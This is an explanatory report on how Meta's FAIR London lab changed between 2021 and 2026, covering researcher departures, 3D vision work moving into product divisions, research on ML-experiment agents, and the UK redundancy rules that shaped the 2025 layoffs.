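In 2021 FAIR London was known for 3D computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning. Over the next five years, its best-known leaders in language processing and reinforcement learning left Meta, and several of the 3D researchers moved to other parts of the company. A newer group in London began researching AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps.

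Most of these researchers have not said when or why they moved. Their papers fill some of the gaps, but the listed affiliations usually name a division, such as "FAIR at Meta" or "GenAI, Meta", rather than a city. Linking a paper to London therefore requires separate evidence that some of its authors worked there.

### Departures in language processing and reinforcement learning

Patrick Lewis, who led the retrieval project as a PhD student, stayed at Meta in London as a research scientist after his doctorate, according to his speaker profile on Underline. By February 10, 2023, he had moved to Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Metacast's *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)* (2023) still described him as London-based. Lewis was not reacting to Zuckerberg's announcements of GenAI on February 27, 2023, or of FAIR's move under Chris Cox in January 2024, since he had already left.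 It is unclear whether he left before or after FAIR moved into Reality Labs in June 2022.

The retrieval method from Lewis's 2020 first-author paper became commercially important after he left Meta. By 2024 he was Cohere's director of machine learning, and TIME described the method as "sweeping through Silicon Valley".

His supervisor, Sebastian Riedel, also left. The bibliography site dblp (*Sebastian Riedel 0001*) lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind and his former ones as Facebook and UCL, but gives no dates. His papers don't show when he moved. ML Anthology (*Riedel, Sebastian*) lists several from 2023, including *Atlas*, a later retrieval system that he and Lewis worked on with others. But Lewis had left Meta by that February, so a 2023 publication date is weak evidence of where Riedel worked that year. The same page lists a 2026 paper by Riedel, his former PhD student Yihong Chen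 and others, so their collaboration from the UCL program continued after he left Meta.

Edward Grefenstette led FAIR's reinforcement learning area before he, too, went to Cohere. The company announced that he would be its head of machine learning, according to Plushcap's summary, *Announcing Cohere London*. Cohere (2024) dates its London office to 2022, so he probably moved around then. He later joined Google DeepMind as a director of research, according to a speaker biography from AMLD, a machine learning conference. He had worked at DeepMind before FAIR.

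Tim Rocktäschel was a manager and area lead at FAIR. He then led DeepMind's work on open-endedness while serving as a professor at UCL. Open-endedness research seeks systems that keep producing new challenges and skills. By April 2026 he had left DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a London company that wants to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) cites reports that investors valued the company at $4 billion when it had about 20 people. Rocktäschel and Grefenstette kept working together after FAIR, and ML Anthology's *Grefenstette, Edward* lists joint papers from 2024 and 2025.

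Three of the four London researchers known to have held dual affiliations in 2021 left Meta. This is weak evidence that a university post made leaving easier. None of the three went back to university full time, and Lewis had no professorship to return to. All four people who left went to other companies, and at least three could do so without leaving London. Local competition for researchers explains the departures at least as well as the dual contracts do. None of the four is known to have publicly blamed a reorganization for their departure.

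### 3D vision moves to GenAI and Reality Labs

Andrea Vedaldi, the fourth dual affiliate, stayed at Meta, but his team did not stay in FAIR. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Andrea Vedaldi FREng* describes him as an Oxford professor and a technical lead at Meta, working on 3D vision and generative AI.

*Meta 3D Gen* (Bensadoun, Monnier and colleagues, July 2024) lists GenAI as the Meta affiliation of all 20 authors, three of whom worked on the project as interns. The four senior contributors included Vedaldi and David Novotny, who describes his former job as research scientist at "Meta AI Research London". The 20 authors also included Benjamin Graham, whom Meta lists in London, and Roman Shapovalov, the second author of the 2021 data set of filmed objects.

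So at least part of London's 3D vision group had moved from FAIR to the product organization by mid-2024. This is the clearest known case of the reorganizations affecting London researchers. The group's members may have moved well before the paper appeared, since the Llama 2 paper had already listed Jeremy Reizenstein, the data set's first author, under GenAI a year earlier.

The system turns a written description into a textured 3D object in under a minute. In the first stage, which takes about 30 seconds, one network draws several views of the object, and another reconstructs its shape and an initial texture from them. The second stage, which takes about 20 seconds, replaces that texture with a sharper one. It can also put new textures on objects made by human artists.

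The team tested it against five commercial systems on 404 descriptions. Judges said 81.7% of its finished objects matched their descriptions, compared with 79.7% for the best competitor. Professional 3D artists also preferred the overall quality of its objects in roughly 60% to 65% of comparisons with three of the competitors.

The work's purpose had shifted since 2021. The earlier data set was for training and comparing reconstruction systems, while 3D Gen was a tool for making content for games, films and virtual worlds, trained partly on an internal collection of 3D objects. This fits GenAI's job of getting research into products, but the team still published a detailed technical report after leaving FAIR.

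By November 2025 part of the team had changed affiliation again. *WorldGen* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists every author under Reality Labs, with Vedaldi as one of three project leads. Shapovalov and two other 3D Gen authors, Tom Monnier and Antoine Toisoul, also worked on it. WorldGen turns text into whole 3D scenes that people can explore or edit in ordinary game software. This is close to Reality Labs' business, and FAIR had left that division almost two years before the paper appeared.

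Vedaldi also continued with more basic research. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists his affiliations as Oxford and "Meta AI", a label too broad to show whether he was back in FAIR. The model estimates the camera position for each image in a set, and the distance to the visible surfaces, in a single pass.

Comparing every piece of every image with every other piece takes the most computation in such a model. In a quarter of the layers that do this, the team limited the information shared between images to 16 small summaries of each. Together with simpler output layers, this cut the memory needed for training to about 30% of the previous version's. The team could then train on about 4 million annotated scenes and videos, more than 15 times as many as before, as well as 18 million videos without annotations. On Sintel, a standard test, the model scored 40.0 on a strict measure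 of camera accuracy, against 22.5 for the previous best.

The 2021 data set had nearly 19,000 videos. For VGGT-Ω, the team filtered about 40 million internal videos down to 0.8 million. Few university labs could match that, so the connection to Meta still mattered to this line of research in 2026. It's less clear how much of the work happened in London, since four authors are listed only at Oxford.

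Novotny is also listed as an author, without an affiliation. By December 2025 he was describing his Meta job in the past tense. He gives no date or reason for leaving, so the timing is not evidence that he lost his job in the October layoffs.

### A newer line of research on agents

London also gained researchers. Roberta Raileanu joined FAIR's London office in October 2021, after a PhD in reinforcement learning under Rob Fergus, who later led the lab. She was still there in February 2023 (Raileanu, 2023). According to her website, her interests then moved toward enabling language models to plan, use tools and make decisions. She co-wrote MLGym, a set of tests for agents that do AI research.

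Yoram Bachrach came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked from 2018 to 2024. He describes himself as a research scientist at "FAIR in London", studying agents and how several of them reason together. Jakob Foerster, who runs a large lab at Oxford, returned to Meta part time to build a multi-agent research team. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, he said he missed being "really deep down in a hard problem" with a team of peers, and praised FAIR for its open science and as one of the few places pursuing ambitious goals with large resources. Very similar reasons drew professors to the lab in 2018.

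Job advertisements show that Meta was still expanding this work in London. Meta had advertised *Research Scientist Intern, Multiagent (PhD)* online by December 2024 and *Research Engineer*, a job studying language-model agents at FAIR London, by March 2025. In the summer of 2025, it advertised a job on a Meta Superintelligence Labs team in Zurich, Paris or London, building personal agents that would "act on our behalf". This job covered many of the same research topics but was aimed at a more definite product. It was not explicitly a FAIR job, so it may have belonged to another part of the division.

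The best-documented result is *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a July 2025 paper by Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues. At least some of the team had connections to London. Bachrach is the last author, Raileanu is a co-author, and the listed institutions include UCL as well as FAIR. It is not known where many of the other 24 authors worked.

The paper is about agents that do machine learning experiments. An agent receives a problem and some data, writes code to train a model, runs the code and tries to improve the result. The team described this as a search with two separate parts:

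- The search policy decides which earlier attempt to work on next. A greedy policy always takes the best one so far. An evolutionary policy keeps a varied population of attempts, and Monte Carlo tree search balances promising attempts against neglected ones.
- The operators are the changes an agent can make, such as drafting a new solution, fixing a bug, improving working code or combining two solutions.

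Separating the search policy from the operators let the team find out which was holding agents back. More sophisticated search policies helped little when used with the operators of AIDE, the leading earlier agent. The team therefore wrote new operators that prompted the agent to start with simple solutions, try more complex ones later, and reason at greater length. The new operators also showed the agent only the past attempts relevant to its current step.

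The test used 22 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per attempt, and won a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the competitors. The best combination of policy and operators raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%, and a rerun with updated software reached 55%. The software clearly mattered a good deal, since AIDE scored about 11 percentage points higher in the team's environment than in its previously published results.

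The team also found that agents often failed to submit their best solution. An agent has to choose using its own validation data, without seeing the final test. Choosing by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The team attributed this gap to overfitting, meaning that solutions were too closely adapted to the validation data.

Toledo and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. They used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model they considered the most capable open model available, for most of the experiments, so even a project on language-model agents did not depend on Llama.

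### The October 2025 cuts in London

There is no public count of the FAIR London jobs lost in the October 2025 layoffs, and no named London researcher appears to have said publicly that they were laid off. The division's overall rate of about one in five can't be used to estimate London's losses, because the size of the London site is also unknown.

British employment law makes the timing uncertain as well. An employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult a recognized trade union or elected staff representatives on ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. Below 20, these collective rules do not apply, but the employer must still follow a fair process and give notice.

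Meta gave American staff a termination date of November 21, 30 days after the announcement. London staff could have left that day only if consultation had started at once and the whole process had taken the minimum time. This is unlikely, because an employer should finish consulting before it gives notice, and the notice period then has to run. With 100 or more redundancies at the site, the earliest possible date would have been December 6. A researcher still employed in London in late November could therefore have been at risk of redundancy, and the October announcement may have led to departures in the new year.

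Around the time of the AI layoffs, news outlets reported that Meta was also cutting employees who reviewed its products for risk and privacy problems, some of them in London. These employees were not FAIR researchers, so their jobs should not be included in estimates of the lab's losses. Their redundancies could still have affected the redundancy procedure, because the legal threshold applies to all the redundancies an employer proposes at an establishment, regardless of team.

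### Research after the layoffs

The agents group was still publishing as FAIR in 2026. In February, *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 research tasks for testing such agents. The paper came from FAIR, Oxford and UCL, and shared many authors with the 2025 study.

A month later, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) presented a new agent and corrected one of the team's earlier conclusions. The 2025 agents had measured their own validation scores, sometimes with different random divisions of the data or with bugs that inflated the results. For AIRA2, the team fixed the divisions in advance. The agent trained its models on 80% of the labeled data, a separate program used 10% to guide the search, and the last 10% was used to choose which solution to submit. The agent never saw the answers for either 10% portion.

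Under these conditions the agent kept improving over 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the problem they had earlier put down to overfitting. The cause matters because a longer search helps little if an agent is overfitting, but more careful measurement can reduce noise.

The new agent also ran eight experiments at once, each on its own processor, and could inspect errors and try again before submitting. On 30 Kaggle competitions, its average result was better than 81.5% of the human entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. The strongest earlier agent had reached 72.7%. AIRA2 also beat the best published human results on six of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks. It ran on Google's Gemini models, so some of its advantage over the 2025 agents probably came from a better language model.

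The author lists are some evidence of how the group fared. AIRA2 lists 20 of the July 2025 paper's 26 authors, and 19 of those 20, including Bachrach and Foerster, had a FAIR affiliation. Raileanu was not on AIRA2, though people can be missing from a paper for many reasons besides leaving. An affiliation can also refer to where someone did the work, even if they have since left, and the two lists include people outside London. Still, such a large overlap five months after the October cuts would be surprising if the cuts had broken up this group.
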